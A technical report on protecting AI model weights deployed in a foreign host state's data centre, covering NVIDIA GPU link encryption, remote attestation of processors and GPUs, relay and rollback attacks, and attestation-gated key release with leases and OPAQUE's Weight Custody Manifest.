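Hopper has no encryption hardware on the links between GPUs. To protect a message, the sending GPU would have to encrypt it into the unprotected part of its memory, and the receiving GPU would have to copy and decrypt it, with a separate key for each of the 28 pairs of GPUs. Hopper's eight-GPU mode, called Protected PCIe, instead leaves this traffic unencrypted, which NVIDIA says is to improve performance. The confidential virtual machine (CVM) also receives all four switches, so no other customer shares the links, but this does not protect against a host that taps the links inside its own server.

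Blackwell's NVLink encryption runs in hardware at close to the full speed of the link, according to a reply in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum. The software arrived later than the chips: one user found that NVLink disappeared in an eight-GPU CVM and was told that support would come in a future release. A later post confirmed that eight B200s were working with full NVLink encryption on driver version 590. By July 2026, NVIDIA listed encrypted NVLink as supported for up to eight GPUs on its B200 and B300 servers.

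Blackwell also allows several CVMs to share a server. On the B300 server that Yin and Wang tested, the host could divide the GPUs into partitions of one, two, four or eight. Two CVMs with two GPUs each ran at the same time, and each could detect only its own pair. Within one CVM, data moved between the GPUs at 510 GB per second. Two four-GPU CVMs also started successfully, but software problems prevented the researchers from running calculations on four or eight GPUs. They did not inspect the NVLink traffic, so their evidence that it was encrypted is the mode the driver reported. A CVM also cannot yet verify the host program that configures the switches.

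If the example server supports the same partitions, it could run two copies of the model. Four B200s have 732 GB of usable memory, which would hold the 400 GB of weights and leave 332 GB for conversation caches. One copy could then keep serving users while the operator restarted the other to get new session keys. This isn't currently possible with NVIDIA's container software, which must assign all the GPUs on a host to a single virtual machine, according to NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*. Yin and Wang used different software, dstack.

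NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the whole Vera Rubin NVL72 rack as a single security domain that includes the links between its chips. According to VentureBeat, the rack encrypts every bus, including those between processors and GPUs. A model too large for eight GPUs could therefore run across many more without sending its intermediate results over an unprotected link. Gu and colleagues' experiments on Hopper can't confirm these product descriptions because Vera Rubin's design is too different.

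| Mode | GPUs protected together | Processor–GPU traffic | NVLink traffic | Key rotation, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, single GPU | 1 | Encrypted | Not used | Supported |
| Hopper, Protected PCIe | 8 | Encrypted | Unencrypted | Not supported |
| Blackwell, single GPU | 1 | Encrypted | Not used | Not supported |
| Blackwell, multiple GPUs | Up to 8 | Encrypted | Encrypted | Not yet released |
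| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | Encrypted | Encrypted | Not yet released |

NVIDIA now also offers an arrangement without a host-run hypervisor, Confidential Bare Metal, which it launched on 21 October 2026, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). NVIDIA describes it as a service for AI developers who control all the software on a dedicated machine, while the machine's owner stays outside the trusted boundary. The provider would presumably run the switch software too, which would remove one of its worries about the host. But the host state would have less control over the machine than with a CVM, since it would supply little more than the building, power and network.

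### Direct access without a bounce buffer

Two standards would let the GPU read and write the CVM's private memory directly. PCIe IDE (Integrity and Data Encryption) encrypts and authenticates traffic in the PCIe hardware. TDISP (TEE Device Interface Security Protocol) governs how a CVM admits a device to its protected environment and removes it.

Under TDISP, the host first assigns the GPU to the CVM. A trusted component on the processor's side then uses SPDM to check the GPU's identity and firmware, and passes the evidence to the CVM, which decides whether to accept the device. If the CVM accepts the GPU, the GPU can access the CVM's private memory. The processor's memory-management hardware blocks access by devices the CVM hasn't accepted. Intel's version is called TDX Connect, and AMD's is called SEV-TIO. The processor and the GPU must both support the standards, and any PCIe switch between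 them must pass the encrypted traffic through.

Direct access would be faster and could close some of the leaks that Gu and colleagues found. With bounce buffers, NVIDIA's programmers must decide for each route which data to encrypt, and they left headers, queue positions and completion signals unencrypted. With direct access, IDE would protect everything on the link, and the queues could stay in private memory. But the CVM would have to trust the GPU more, because faulty or malicious GPU firmware could then read the CVM's private memory, which bounce buffers prevent.

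Blackwell's hardware supports direct access, but software support has lagged. Nertney and Mandakolathur list direct access as an alternative for systems with suitable firmware and drivers, but later in the same paper describe it as a future feature. Gu and colleagues checked the release notes for driver version 590 and found that Hopper and Blackwell still supported only bounce buffers. Linux 6.19, released in February 2026, added initial support for PCIe link encryption and device authentication, with more planned for later versions. In May 2026, Yin and Wang still described direct access as missing from mainstream software. On that evidence, an operator setting up the example server should plan to use bounce buffers.

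## Remote attestation of the hardware and software

Before the provider lets anyone decrypt the weights on the example server, it needs evidence that the processor and all eight GPUs are genuine, that their protections are on, and that the agreed software is running. The provider can't visit the machine, and the host could alter an ordinary program that reported these facts, so attestation relies on reports that the chips themselves sign. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that each chip derives its signing key from a secret in its root of trust, the built-in key and code on which its later security claims depend. The vendor certifies that signing key through a chain of certificates that ends at the vendor's own root certificate.

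A program called the verifier checks the reports. It can run in the provider's country, in the host state, in a chip vendor's cloud or inside the confidential virtual machine (CVM). The verifier does the same calculations wherever it runs, but its location determines whose network connection and cooperation each check requires.

### Checking one GPU

Gu and colleagues followed an attestation of their H100 by intercepting calls in NVIDIA's driver and attestation tools. It has five steps:

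1. The verifier picks a fresh random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the GPU.
2. It collects the GPU's certificates and checks each signature up to NVIDIA's root.
3. It asks NVIDIA whether the company has revoked any of them.
4. The GPU returns a signed report containing the nonce, and the verifier checks both.
5. The verifier compares the measurements in the report with values that NVIDIA has published.

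The nonce prevents the host from replaying an old report, such as one it recorded before altering the machine. The nonce is 32 bytes long, so an old report has a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of containing the right one.

The certificate chain begins with the device identity key, which NVIDIA burns into the chip's fuses during manufacture. NVIDIA issues a certificate for this key, but the GPU signs reports with a separate attestation key. When the GPU starts, it derives the attestation key from the fused secret and measurements of its firmware, then uses the device identity key to sign a certificate for the attestation key. Different firmware would therefore produce a different attestation key.

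The full chain has five certificates. Two come from the GPU and three, including the root, come from the driver. A compromised driver could supply a false root and a matching false chain, so the verifier replaces the root it receives with its own copy.

The certificates make it less clear which of the GPU's processors produces the report. NVIDIA's patents reserve the fused key for SEC2, but Gu and colleagues found that the device identity certificate corresponds to the GSP's boot code. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user on NVIDIA's developer forum also describes the driver requesting signed measurements from the GSP. The verifier follows the same steps whichever processor produces the report.

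Each GPU's report holds 64 records, each with the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. A separate block lists the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the card. The example server's eight GPUs would produce 512 records.

The verifier needs reference values to check the GPU's hashes against, so NVIDIA publishes a reference integrity manifest (RIM), a signed list of permitted hashes, for each version of the driver and the VBIOS. The verifier downloads the two manifests that match the GPU's versions and checks their signatures through a separate certificate chain. It then compares the hashes, and the attestation fails if any of them doesn't match.

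NVIDIA runs a service based on OCSP (Online Certificate Status Protocol) to check whether certificates have been revoked. According to NVIDIA's *API Documentation*, the service returns "good", "revoked" or "unknown" for each certificate. The manifests' certificates need this check too. If NVIDIA revokes one, its *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* says the user can no longer use the driver or VBIOS and must switch to another version. A server could therefore pass attestation one day and fail the next even though nothing on it had changed, which would give NVIDIA, or a government that could direct it, a way to cut the server off.

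When every check succeeds, software in the CVM sets the GPU to a "ready" state, which lets programs run on it. NVIDIA warns operators not to switch this state off, because the driver then fails to load until they reset the virtual machine. Since the CVM's own software sets the state, a remote provider can rely on it only after confirming what that software is, which requires a report from the processor.

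### Checking the processor and the CVM

On an Intel machine, the CVM first asks the TDX Module for a local report. _PAL*M_ (2026) lists the report's contents as measurements of the virtual machine's image and of the TDX Module, plus data that the CVM supplies. The processor adds an authentication tag that depends on a secret key inside it. Nobody elsewhere can check this tag, so a small Intel program called the quoting enclave, which runs in its own protected region, signs the report with an attestation key. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes how a key certified by Intel for that processor signs the attestation key. The signed report is called a quote, and a verifier anywhere can follow its certificates to Intel's root.

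In AMD's SEV-SNP, the CVM sends its data to AMD's security processor, which returns a report containing the launch measurement (a hash of the virtual machine's initial contents), the firmware versions and the CVM's data. The security processor signs the report itself, without a separate signing program, using a key specific to that chip and its firmware versions. AMD's certificates link that key to AMD's root certificate.

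The field for supplied data, which carries the verifier's nonce, can also tie the report to an encryption key. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) points out that attestation establishes the properties of an environment, but the sender also needs to know that its data will reach that environment. Otherwise, the host could forward a valid report from a protected machine and receive the decryption key on an unprotected one. The CVM can prevent this by creating a key pair in its private memory and including a hash of the public key in the report. The provider then encrypts its secrets with that public key, so only the reported CVM can read them. Cohere, which develops language models, uses keys created inside the CVM to receive users' encrypted requests and says it never gets those keys.

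Intel and AMD don't publish the expected measurement of the CVM, because they don't know what their customers will run. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes a workflow in which the provider builds and signs the image, so it can calculate the measurement in advance. Intel or AMD must supply the certificates for the processor's keys, the lists of revoked certificates and the firmware versions they consider secure. The verifier may keep copies of all these and check reports without contacting the vendor until the copies expire.

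### NVIDIA's online service and its local verifier

The NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) is a cloud service that performs the GPU checks for the customer. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the service, NRAS compares the GPU's evidence with trusted reference values and returns a signed token containing the result. The customer then only has to check NVIDIA's signature on the token, but can't get a token when NRAS is down. An outage can also affect Intel's attestation service, Intel Trust Authority, which normally passes GPU evidence to NRAS. Intel (2026) warns that Trust Authority returns no token at all if NRAS is unavailable. If the nonce expires during a long delay, the customer must start again.

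The local verifier runs the comparison on the customer's own machine. NVIDIA's *nvTrust*, a public collection of confidential-computing tools, included local verifiers under an open-source licence, so outsiders can inspect and modify the code. However, NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* shows that the program still fetches manifests and revocation answers from NVIDIA's cloud. Running it locally therefore removes the dependence on NRAS, but the customer still has to trust NVIDIA's root certificate and published hashes, and can't sign replacements for either.

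NVIDIA's advice for air-gapped systems, which have no connection to outside networks, is confusing. Checking signatures and certificates requires no network, but a complete check also needs manifests and revocation answers. Yet NVIDIA's *Deployment Guide* recommends local attestation for these systems, and *Nvidia Hopper H100*, a page by the confidential-computing company Edgeless Systems, states that a customer can verify the GPU offline. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations*, a design for running a developer's secret model on a customer's servers, resolves part of the conflict by telling operators to store the manifests beforehand. The contents of NVIDIA's *Attestation SDK C++* documentation list a way to keep manifests in ordinary files but no equivalent for revocation answers.

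NVIDIA's Trust Outpost is for sites with strict data-sovereignty rules or no outside connection. Customers run it on their own premises and need an agreement with NVIDIA to get it. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* says that it stores both manifests and revocation data, but doesn't give a limit on how old the stored revocation data may be.

That limit matters because the stored items expire at very different times. NVIDIA's example of a revocation answer, from September 2024, has its next update due exactly 24 hours later. In Intel's sample result for two Blackwell GPUs, the GPUs' own certificates expire in the year 9999, but the certificates behind the VBIOS and driver manifests expire on 17 October and 8 December 2027. If a site holding manifests with these dates lost contact with NVIDIA in early December 2026, its revocation answers would be out of date within a day, and its first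 manifest certificate would expire a little over ten months later.

| Data | Source | When the verifier needs it | Can the site store it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU certificates | NVIDIA, through the GPU and driver | Every attestation | Yes, with no practical expiry |
| Manifests for the driver and VBIOS | NVIDIA's manifest service | Every attestation, with new files after an update | Yes, until their certificates expire |
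| Revocation answers for GPUs and manifests | NVIDIA's OCSP service | Every attestation | Yes, but for only a day in NVIDIA's example |
| Token from the online service | NRAS | Every attestation that uses NRAS | No, because each answers a new nonce |
| Processor certificates | Intel or AMD | Every attestation, with new ones after some firmware updates | Yes |
| Processor revocation lists and secure firmware versions | Intel or AMD | Every attestation | Yes, until they expire |
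| Expected measurement of the CVM | The provider | Every attestation, with a new value for each new image | Yes |

NVIDIA lets users decide how often to refresh the manifests. *NVIDIA Endorsement Distribution API*, a wiki page of the IETF, the internet's main standards body, notes that the manifest service sends no instructions about how long to keep a file. Revocation answers are harder to store, partly because they expire quickly. A verifier may also include its own nonce in an OCSP request to make sure the answer is fresh, as in Intel's sample. An offline verifier has to omit the nonce, because a stored answer can't contain one chosen later.

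A verifier can technically accept expired data, since old signatures remain mathematically valid. But the provider would risk accepting an attacker's use of a key that NVIDIA had since revoked. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* includes expired data among the cases that must "fail closed", so that the server gets no key. A site meant to keep running after a break with NVIDIA would need its provider to agree to a different rule in advance.

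The verifier could instead run in the provider's country and fetch NVIDIA's data there. The server abroad would then need a connection to the provider but not to NVIDIA. This is convenient in normal times, but it would not help the host state after a break with the provider.

NVIDIA also controls access to the services. It announced that all three (NRAS, manifests and revocation) would require an API key, a code identifying the customer's account, from 15 August 2025. The Deployment Guide still calls the key optional but says it will become mandatory. Under the licence in the API documentation, users without an enterprise licence may use the services only to develop a product. The terms that NVIDIA (2026) updated in September also cover Trust Outpost, so customers who move the data onto their own premises are still bound by NVIDIA's terms.

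These requirements apply mainly when the server starts. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, attestation typically happens once, at start-up, and adds no delay to users' requests afterwards. A running model could therefore keep running if the server lost contact with NVIDIA, unless the provider required repeated checks. But a power failure or a driver crash would force a restart, and the server would have to pass attestation again.

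### Combining the reports

Composite attestation checks the processor and the GPUs together. With Intel Trust Authority, client software collects a TDX quote and, separately, evidence from the GPU driver. Intel verifies the quote, obtains NVIDIA's result for the GPUs and returns both in one token. A request can cover up to eight GPUs, the number in the example server. *C8s* (2026), a design for managing many confidential machines as a cluster, similarly adds the GPU's evidence to a combined report and bases trust in the whole machine on the processor.

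Valid reports from the processor and the GPU don't show that the two are in the same machine. Intel and NVIDIA each certify their own chips, and neither certificate names the other company's chip. Intel's documentation allows the GPU to be "local or remote", as long as the driver runs on the GPU's server.

A dishonest host could deceive the provider by combining genuine evidence from two servers. Suppose server A has a genuine confidential virtual machine (CVM) but is connected to a fake GPU that records everything it receives, while server B has a genuine GPU. The host obtains a quote from A and a GPU report from B, and sends them to the provider together. NVIDIA's workflow requires the same nonce in all the evidence, but the host can pass the nonce to both servers, so both reports would be genuine and fresh. *PRA-TLS* (2026) calls this kind of deception a relay attack, in which the attacker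 presents valid evidence from one environment as evidence about another.

The encrypted session between the driver and the GPU can defeat a relay attack, in which the host presents a fake GPU on server A and forwards attestation requests to a genuine GPU on server B. Edgeless Systems explains that an H100 signs its firmware measurements together with the values for the Diffie-Hellman key exchange. The driver in the confidential virtual machine (CVM) typically checks that signature and then uses the same values to agree on a session key. The fake GPU can't produce the signature. If the host forwards the whole exchange to server B, only the genuine GPU there gets the session key, and the host sees encrypted traffic.

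The protection depends on which software checks the GPU. If a program outside the CVM collects the processor and GPU reports and forwards them, nothing proves that the GPU in the report is the one that will receive the weights. The measured software in the CVM must verify the GPU itself, open the session, and load the model only if both steps succeed. The provider can then use the processor's report to confirm that this software is running. With eight GPUs, the CVM must repeat the check for each. Intel's sample result includes an identifying number for every GPU, so a provider could also compare the eight numbers with a list it made when the servers were shipped.

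This gives the CVM a private connection to genuine GPUs, which is enough to keep the weights secret from a host that controls only software. It doesn't establish that all the chips are in one building. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) proposes binding a CVM's report to evidence from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that records how a machine started. The evidence then has two independent roots of trust, the processor's manufacturer and the operator of the data centre. The paper proves in a formal model that this design prevents relay attacks even when all the host's software is malicious. The design is intended for customers of commercial clouds, who can reasonably trust the cloud company to confirm the machine's location. Here the operator is the host state or a company under its laws, so the provider would be asking a potential attacker to confirm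 where the server is.

*PRA-TLS* uses another method to detect relays between protected programs. Two programs on the same machine can derive the same secret key from its processor if they use the same settings. One program encrypts a nonce and the other tries to decrypt it, which fails if they are on different machines. A GPU can't derive the processor's key, so the method wouldn't work for GPUs without new hardware support.

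### The missing evidence about NVLink switches

The GPUs' reports don't cover the software that controls the switches connecting the GPUs. On the B300 server that Yin and Wang tested, this software is Fabric Manager, a program that runs on the host. Before a CVM starts, Fabric Manager sets up the GPU partitions and the switches' routing tables, which determine where each GPU's traffic can go.

From inside the CVM, the tenant could check the TDX evidence, the GPUs' reports, their CC mode and ready state, which GPUs were connected and whether the links appeared healthy. The tenant could not check the Fabric Manager program, its configuration or the routing tables. Every GPU could therefore pass attestation while the host ran an altered Fabric Manager. Yin and Wang conclude that tenants on such servers still have to trust the host's switch software, whereas tenants with a single-GPU CVM do not.

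If Blackwell's NVLink encryption works as NVIDIA describes, a host that misdirected the traffic would get only encrypted data, though it could still interrupt the model or observe the volume and timing of messages. If the encryption had a flaw, protection would depend on correct routing, and the tenant has no evidence that the routing is correct.

Yin and Wang suggest moving Fabric Manager into a virtual machine that can be attested, and signing the routing tables. They tested the B300, but the same problem would affect the B200s in the example wherever the host controls the switches.

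### What a valid report leaves unproved

An attestation report can show that a GPU runs the firmware NVIDIA published, but not that the firmware is free of bugs or hidden functions. The published hash is computed from that same firmware, so it would match either way. *TEE Anchor* states that the vendor knows either the attestation key or the secret from which the chip derives it. The vendor could therefore sign a report for a machine that doesn't exist, and the verifier would accept it.

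Attestation may not detect physical tampering. A probe attached to the memory modules doesn't alter any firmware, so the measurements still match. An attacker who extracted an attestation key from a chip could also sign reports for a machine with no protection.

Rezabek and colleagues observe that existing CVM attestation certifies which code is running but not where. If the host state moved the example server to an ally's laboratory, the server would produce the same valid measurements there. This would matter under an export agreement that restricted the hardware to one country.

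The measurements describe programs as they started, so an attacker who later exploited a flaw in the approved inference server could make it send out the weights without changing the launch measurement. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists vulnerable inference code among the threats that confidential computing does not protect against, along with a malicious image supplied by the model provider and an application that logs users' data. The last two matter more to the host state than to the provider, since the state's officials would be typing their questions into software that someone else wrote.

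The host state can also use attestation to check that the CVM runs an image its own experts have approved. But the hash in the attestation report helps only if the experts know what the image contains. NVIDIA suggests source review, outside audits or reproducible builds for sensitive deployments. With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source code gets an identical file, so the experts could inspect the code, compile it and confirm that the file's hash matches the one in the report. They could look for a hidden expiry date or a connection that sends prompts abroad, but they would have to repeat the work for every update.

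## Releasing the decryption key only to attested hardware

The host state can keep the encrypted weights on its own disks because the key broker holds the key and sends it only if the server's attestation reports meet a release policy. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes a commercial version of the problem. A company that has spent millions training a model wants to license it for use on a customer's machines, but a customer who copied the weights could stop paying. In this design, the encrypted file goes to the customer's storage, while the key and the policy go to the broker. The file and the key are available together only inside a confidential virtual machine (CVM).

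### From the encrypted file to the running model

For the 400 GB example, the protocol would run as follows:

1. **Encrypt the weights.** The provider generates a random 256-bit data key and encrypts the file with AES-GCM. The US standard limits one AES-GCM message to about 68.7 GB, so the provider has to split the file into at least six pieces. Pieces of 1 GB would be more practical, since a damaged piece would then cost only 1 GB of repeated transfer.
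2. **Wrap the data key.** The provider encrypts the data key with a second key, the wrapping key, and gives the wrapping key to the broker. To change brokers later, the provider re-encrypts 32 bytes instead of 400 GB.
3. **Ship the file.** The encrypted weights and the wrapped data key go to the host state. A connection of 10 gigabits per second would carry them in a little over five minutes. The host can copy these files freely but can't read them.
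4. **Start the CVM.** The host starts the image that the provider has approved. The CVM creates a key pair in its private memory.
5. **Attest the processor and GPUs.** The CVM gets a nonce from the broker, checks all eight GPUs and opens an encrypted session with each. It then requests a processor report containing H(nonce ∥ public key), the hash of the nonce joined to its public key.
6. **Check the policy.** The broker verifies the evidence and compares it with the release policy.
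7. **Send the key.** The broker unwraps the data key and encrypts it with the CVM's public key. The host carries this message but can't open it, because the private key never leaves the CVM.
8. **Decrypt the weights.** The CVM recovers the data key and decrypts the file piece by piece, checking each piece's authentication tag.
9. **Load the GPUs.** The CVM sends each GPU its 50 GB through the bounce buffers and erases its own readable copies.

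Several parties can interrupt this sequence:

| Stage | Who can stop it |
|---|---|
| Encrypting and shipping the weights | The provider |
| Starting the CVM | The host state |
| Attesting the hardware | The host state, or a vendor that withholds current certificates or revocation data |
| Checking the policy | Whoever maintains the list of approved hardware and software |
| Sending the key | Whoever runs the broker or controls the wrapping key |
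| Decrypting and loading | The host state, or the provider through the software it wrote |

The wrapping key can be stored in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without revealing them. Fortanix (2025) announced an on-premises product with NVIDIA that combines an HSM with joint attestation of the processor and GPU. If the broker and its HSM were in the host state, the server could restart without contacting the provider. But the provider would then rely on the HSM, as well as the server, to withstand attacks by a government that possessed both.

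### NVIDIA's reference architecture

NVIDIA published a blueprint for this kind of deployment in March 2026. It uses Kubernetes, software that manages programs across many servers. Each program runs in a container, which packages it with the files it needs, and Kubernetes groups related containers into pods. Pods normally share the host's operating system kernel. Confidential Containers, an open-source project, instead gives each pod its own small CVM without requiring changes to the application, as NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* explains.

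The blueprint divides steps 5 to 8 among several programs. An attestation agent in the CVM contacts the broker, collects the hardware evidence and sends it. The broker forwards the evidence to an attestation service, which compares it with approved measurements from a third service, the reference value provider. The attestation service can also pass evidence to NVIDIA's or Intel's online verifier.

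If the checks succeed, the broker returns a token to the agent, which uses it to request the model's key. The broker fetches the key from its key store and sends it to the Confidential Data Hub, another program in the CVM. The hub passes the key to the inference container, which decrypts the model.

This division matters to a host state negotiating for control. If the state ran the broker and held the wrapping key but the provider kept the reference value service, the provider could still prevent the next start by deleting one approved measurement. The broker would then have no grounds for releasing the key. An agreement that settled only who held the key would still let the provider cut off the state in this way.

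NVIDIA also notes that the owner of the machines can't assume that the tenant's software is harmless. A host state would have the same concern about a provider's program running in its data centre. The virtual machine helps by confining the program, and the host can filter its network traffic.

### A sample release policy

A policy for the example server might contain these conditions:

| Subject | Condition |
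|---|---|
| Processor | A genuine Intel or AMD processor running a CVM, with debugging off |
| GPUs | Eight B200s whose identifying numbers appear on the shipping list |
| GPU settings | CC mode and NVLink encryption on |
| Firmware and drivers | Approved versions only, with no revoked certificates |
| Program | The exact CVM image and inference program, started with the listed settings |
| Freshness | A nonce that the broker issued in the last five minutes and has not accepted before |
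| Expiry | No new keys after 31 December 2028 |
| Authority | Signatures from both the provider and the organisation running the broker |

OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, uses a file called the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM) to identify a set of weights and state the conditions for unlocking them. Imran Siddique of OPAQUE explains in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* that the manifest is signed by both the model's builder and a custodian, who operates the key-release service. The two signatures prevent either party from changing the agreed policy alone.

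The broker must also be set up in advance to accept only the approved manifest. Otherwise an attacker could write a permissive policy, sign it with two keys of their own and present it with their request. Both signatures would be valid even though neither signer was entitled to approve the release. OPAQUE's broker therefore stores the approved manifest's identity and rejects any other manifest.

Joint signatures would prevent the provider from quietly adding conditions, as long as the custodian was independent of the provider. Whoever ran the broker could still switch it off.

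Firmware conditions are harder to maintain. If the policy lists exact versions, every security update requires a new policy. A rule that accepts any version above a minimum avoids this, but it also admits future versions that the provider has not examined. According to an IETF draft on credentials for attested programs, a change in evidence may force a change in policy, which could be a significant obstacle to adoption.

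A policy that requires exact versions also lets the provider cut off the host state without openly refusing access. If NVIDIA revoked the certificate for an old driver, the server would need a newer one. If the provider didn't approve that version, the old driver would fail attestation and the new one would fail the policy, so the broker would withhold the key. An access guarantee would therefore need to specify who must approve updates and how quickly.

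### Why the permitted program matters

The broker uses attestation to identify the program requesting the key. Once the program has the key, the hardware protects it from outsiders but doesn't check what it does with the weights.

If the approved inference program includes a function that saves the loaded model in another file format, a host that can call this function could write all 400 GB to its own disk unencrypted. The attack would need no flaw in the chips, and every attestation report would remain valid. In the Agentic AI Foundation article, Siddique therefore says that someone must review the serving program for any path that could export weights or keys.

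Such a path may have an innocent purpose. A debugging tool might save the program's memory after a crash, or an administrator's login might allow commands inside the CVM. An option to load a plug-in would be just as dangerous if the host could supply the plug-in. A sound policy excludes these functions or requires the settings that disable them. In Confidential AI's system, a container started from the approved image with different settings can receive the encrypted weights but not their key.

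The broker also has to identify which container on a machine is requesting the key. Confidential AI's system, c8s, can protect a whole Kubernetes machine as one CVM. The processor's report measures the software present at launch, which includes the program that starts containers but not the containers started later. Two pods on the same machine therefore have the same launch measurements. If the broker checked only these measurements, a host could start its own container beside the inference program and obtain the model's key.

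To prevent this, the system needs a separate identity for each workload, which it can tie to the report through the field for supplied data. That identity has to come from inside the CVM, because the Kubernetes software that assigns pods to machines is outside the protected boundary and could supply a false one. Confidential AI found two further complications: the interface that starts containers does not represent pods, and the containers that fetch secrets start before the main program whose identity the broker is meant to check.

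NVIDIA's architecture gives each pod its own CVM, so a hostile pod can't share one with the inference program. But the container image arrives after the CVM has started, so the measured software must check the image before running it. Otherwise, the host could substitute another.

These controls also restrict legitimate changes. If the host state added a local-language filter or fixed a bug in the inference program, the new version would have a different measurement, and the broker would not release the key to it until the policy's signatories approved the change.

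### One release, a release at every restart, or a lease

The provider can choose how often the server needs the broker's approval. Requiring approval more often gives the provider more control, but the host state then loses access to the model sooner if the broker stops responding.

**One-time release.** The broker sends the data key once, and the server can use it from then on. The CVM's memory contents are lost when it restarts, so it must store the data key on disk in a form that only the approved software can open. AMD's SEV-SNP supports this by letting a CVM request a second key derived from a secret in the chip and the CVM's measurement. The CVM encrypts, or "seals", the data key with this second key. After a restart, the same software on the same processor can derive the second key again and recover the data key without the broker.

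The provider can't use the broker to recall a sealed key. The host state keeps the model if the broker fails, but a replacement processor couldn't open the sealed key. Updated software couldn't either, unless the old version had a way to pass the key on. The CVM also has to check the GPUs again at each restart, which requires current data from NVIDIA or permission to rely on stored data.

The CVM keeps the data key only in memory, so it must request the key from the broker each time it starts. The provider can block the next start but can't interrupt a model that is already running. If the broker stops responding, the host state can keep using the model until the next power failure, driver crash or planned restart.

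That could be a short time. If restarts happened at random, once every 60 days on average, a server's chance of running for t days without one would be e^(−t/60), or 22% for 90 days and 5% for 180. Of ten independent servers, about two on average would still be running after 90 days, and there would be a 60% chance that none was running after 180. The host state could postpone planned restarts, but it would also have to postpone security updates and the renewal of session keys.

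The broker gives the server a short lease, which is permission to run for a fixed period, and the server must renew it before it ends. In the WCM design, a server whose lease lapses must stop serving users and wipe its key. With a seven-day lease renewed every day, the host state would have between six and seven days left on the lease if the broker stopped responding.

| Arrangement | What the provider can still stop through the broker | What the host state loses if the broker goes silent |
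|---|---|---|
| One-time release with a sealed key | Nothing on the original server | The ability to move to a new processor or, usually, to updated software |
| Release at every restart | The next start | The model at the next restart |
| Seven-day lease, renewed daily | The running model, within seven days | The model after six or seven days, or sooner if it restarts |

The last row is for a server that also needs the broker at each restart. A provider could combine a sealed key with a lease, so that the server could restart during the seven days without the broker.

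Besides enforcing payment or policy, leases can improve security. If researchers found a serious flaw in the server's firmware, the provider could refuse renewal until the operator installed the fix. If the key were released only at restart, the vulnerable server could keep running for months. But a lease can't recover weights that the host has already extracted. A seven-day lease also turns a long technical outage into a cutoff, because the server can't distinguish a broker that has failed from one whose operator has decided to end the arrangement.

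An expiring certificate offers less control. DigiCert, a certificate issuer, showed the log of a deployment in which a server received a 90-day certificate tied to its attestation and then a model key about a second later. After 90 days, other machines should stop accepting the certificate, but its expiry wouldn't erase a key already in the server's memory. The system also recorded the deployment in a public log, which could help the provider and host state settle a dispute about when the key was released.

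### Clocks and restored copies

Whoever runs the broker controls the clock that enforces the policy's final date, but a lease has to expire inside the CVM, on a machine the host controls. An ordinary virtual machine gets the time from its hypervisor or from a time server on the network. If the inference program trusted the hypervisor's date, a host could set it back by a day every day and the lease would never end.

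A running CVM can measure elapsed time instead. TDX and newer SEV-SNP processors can provide a counter that advances at a known rate and that the hypervisor can't alter. The program records the counter's value, c₀, before it requests a renewal. If f is the number of ticks per second and L the length of the lease in seconds, the program must stop when its current value c satisfies:

(c − c₀) / f ≥ L

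The program should start timing the new lease before it sends the request. If it started when the broker's answer arrived, a host could hold the answer back for a week, deliver it just before the old lease ended, and gain an extra week.

The counter doesn't carry the lease across a restart. This doesn't matter if the server has to request a new key and lease from the broker anyway. But if the CVM has sealed the key on its disk with an expiry date, it must get the current date again after a power failure. An independent time service could send the time in a signed message containing the CVM's nonce. The host state would then depend on that service as well, and the host could still block its messages.

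A host can also defeat an expiry with a rollback attack, in which it restores old files. Suppose the CVM saves a sealed record stating that six days remain on its lease. The host copies the disk, waits until the lease has run out and puts the copy back. The record is genuine, so the CVM cannot tell that it is old by decrypting it or checking its signature.

The CVM can detect that the host has restored an old lease record by using a monotonic counter, a number that secure hardware can increase but never decrease. Each time the CVM saves the lease, it increases the counter and includes the new value in the record. At start-up, it rejects any record whose value is lower than the counter's. The counter must be outside the host's control, and the CVM must check that it is communicating with the original device. Otherwise, the host could restore the disk and replace the counter too.

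The host might also go back to an older approved program whose expiry check had a bug. The broker can prevent that by removing the program's measurement from the policy, but not on a server that can open a sealed key without the broker. Such a server needs its own record of the oldest version it may run, with the same protection against rollback.

Even with a sound clock, wiping the data key doesn't stop the model, because the GPUs already hold the decrypted weights. The inference program has to stop answering requests and erase the weights from the GPUs, for example by resetting the GPUs. In the Agentic AI Foundation article, Siddique warns that a change of state in a Python program doesn't prove that the memory is empty. He leaves the choice of a suitable time source to the teams that deploy WCM.

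### The Weight Custody Manifest and existing products

OPAQUE released WCM in September 2026 as an open specification for developers to try, with software and a public test suite. Siddique says in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) that confidential AI had so far protected customers from the model, whereas WCM "protects the model from the customer". A provider sending weights to a foreign government would need the kind of protection WCM offers.

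The public demonstration tests only the release decision. One ordinary Python program acts as both broker and server, using synthetic attestation evidence and a placeholder key. It loads no model and uses no protected hardware. The broker released the key when Siddique supplied the approved measurement, and refused when he changed the measurement because the new value wasn't on the approved list.

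The test suite also can't show that a real server protects the weights, because it uses synthetic certificate roots and omits the cryptographic checks on GPU evidence. Its 91 cases, all of which passed, cover signatures, release decisions, behaviour after release and models derived from the original. They show that the software follows the specification in those cases, which is useful to someone writing another version of it.

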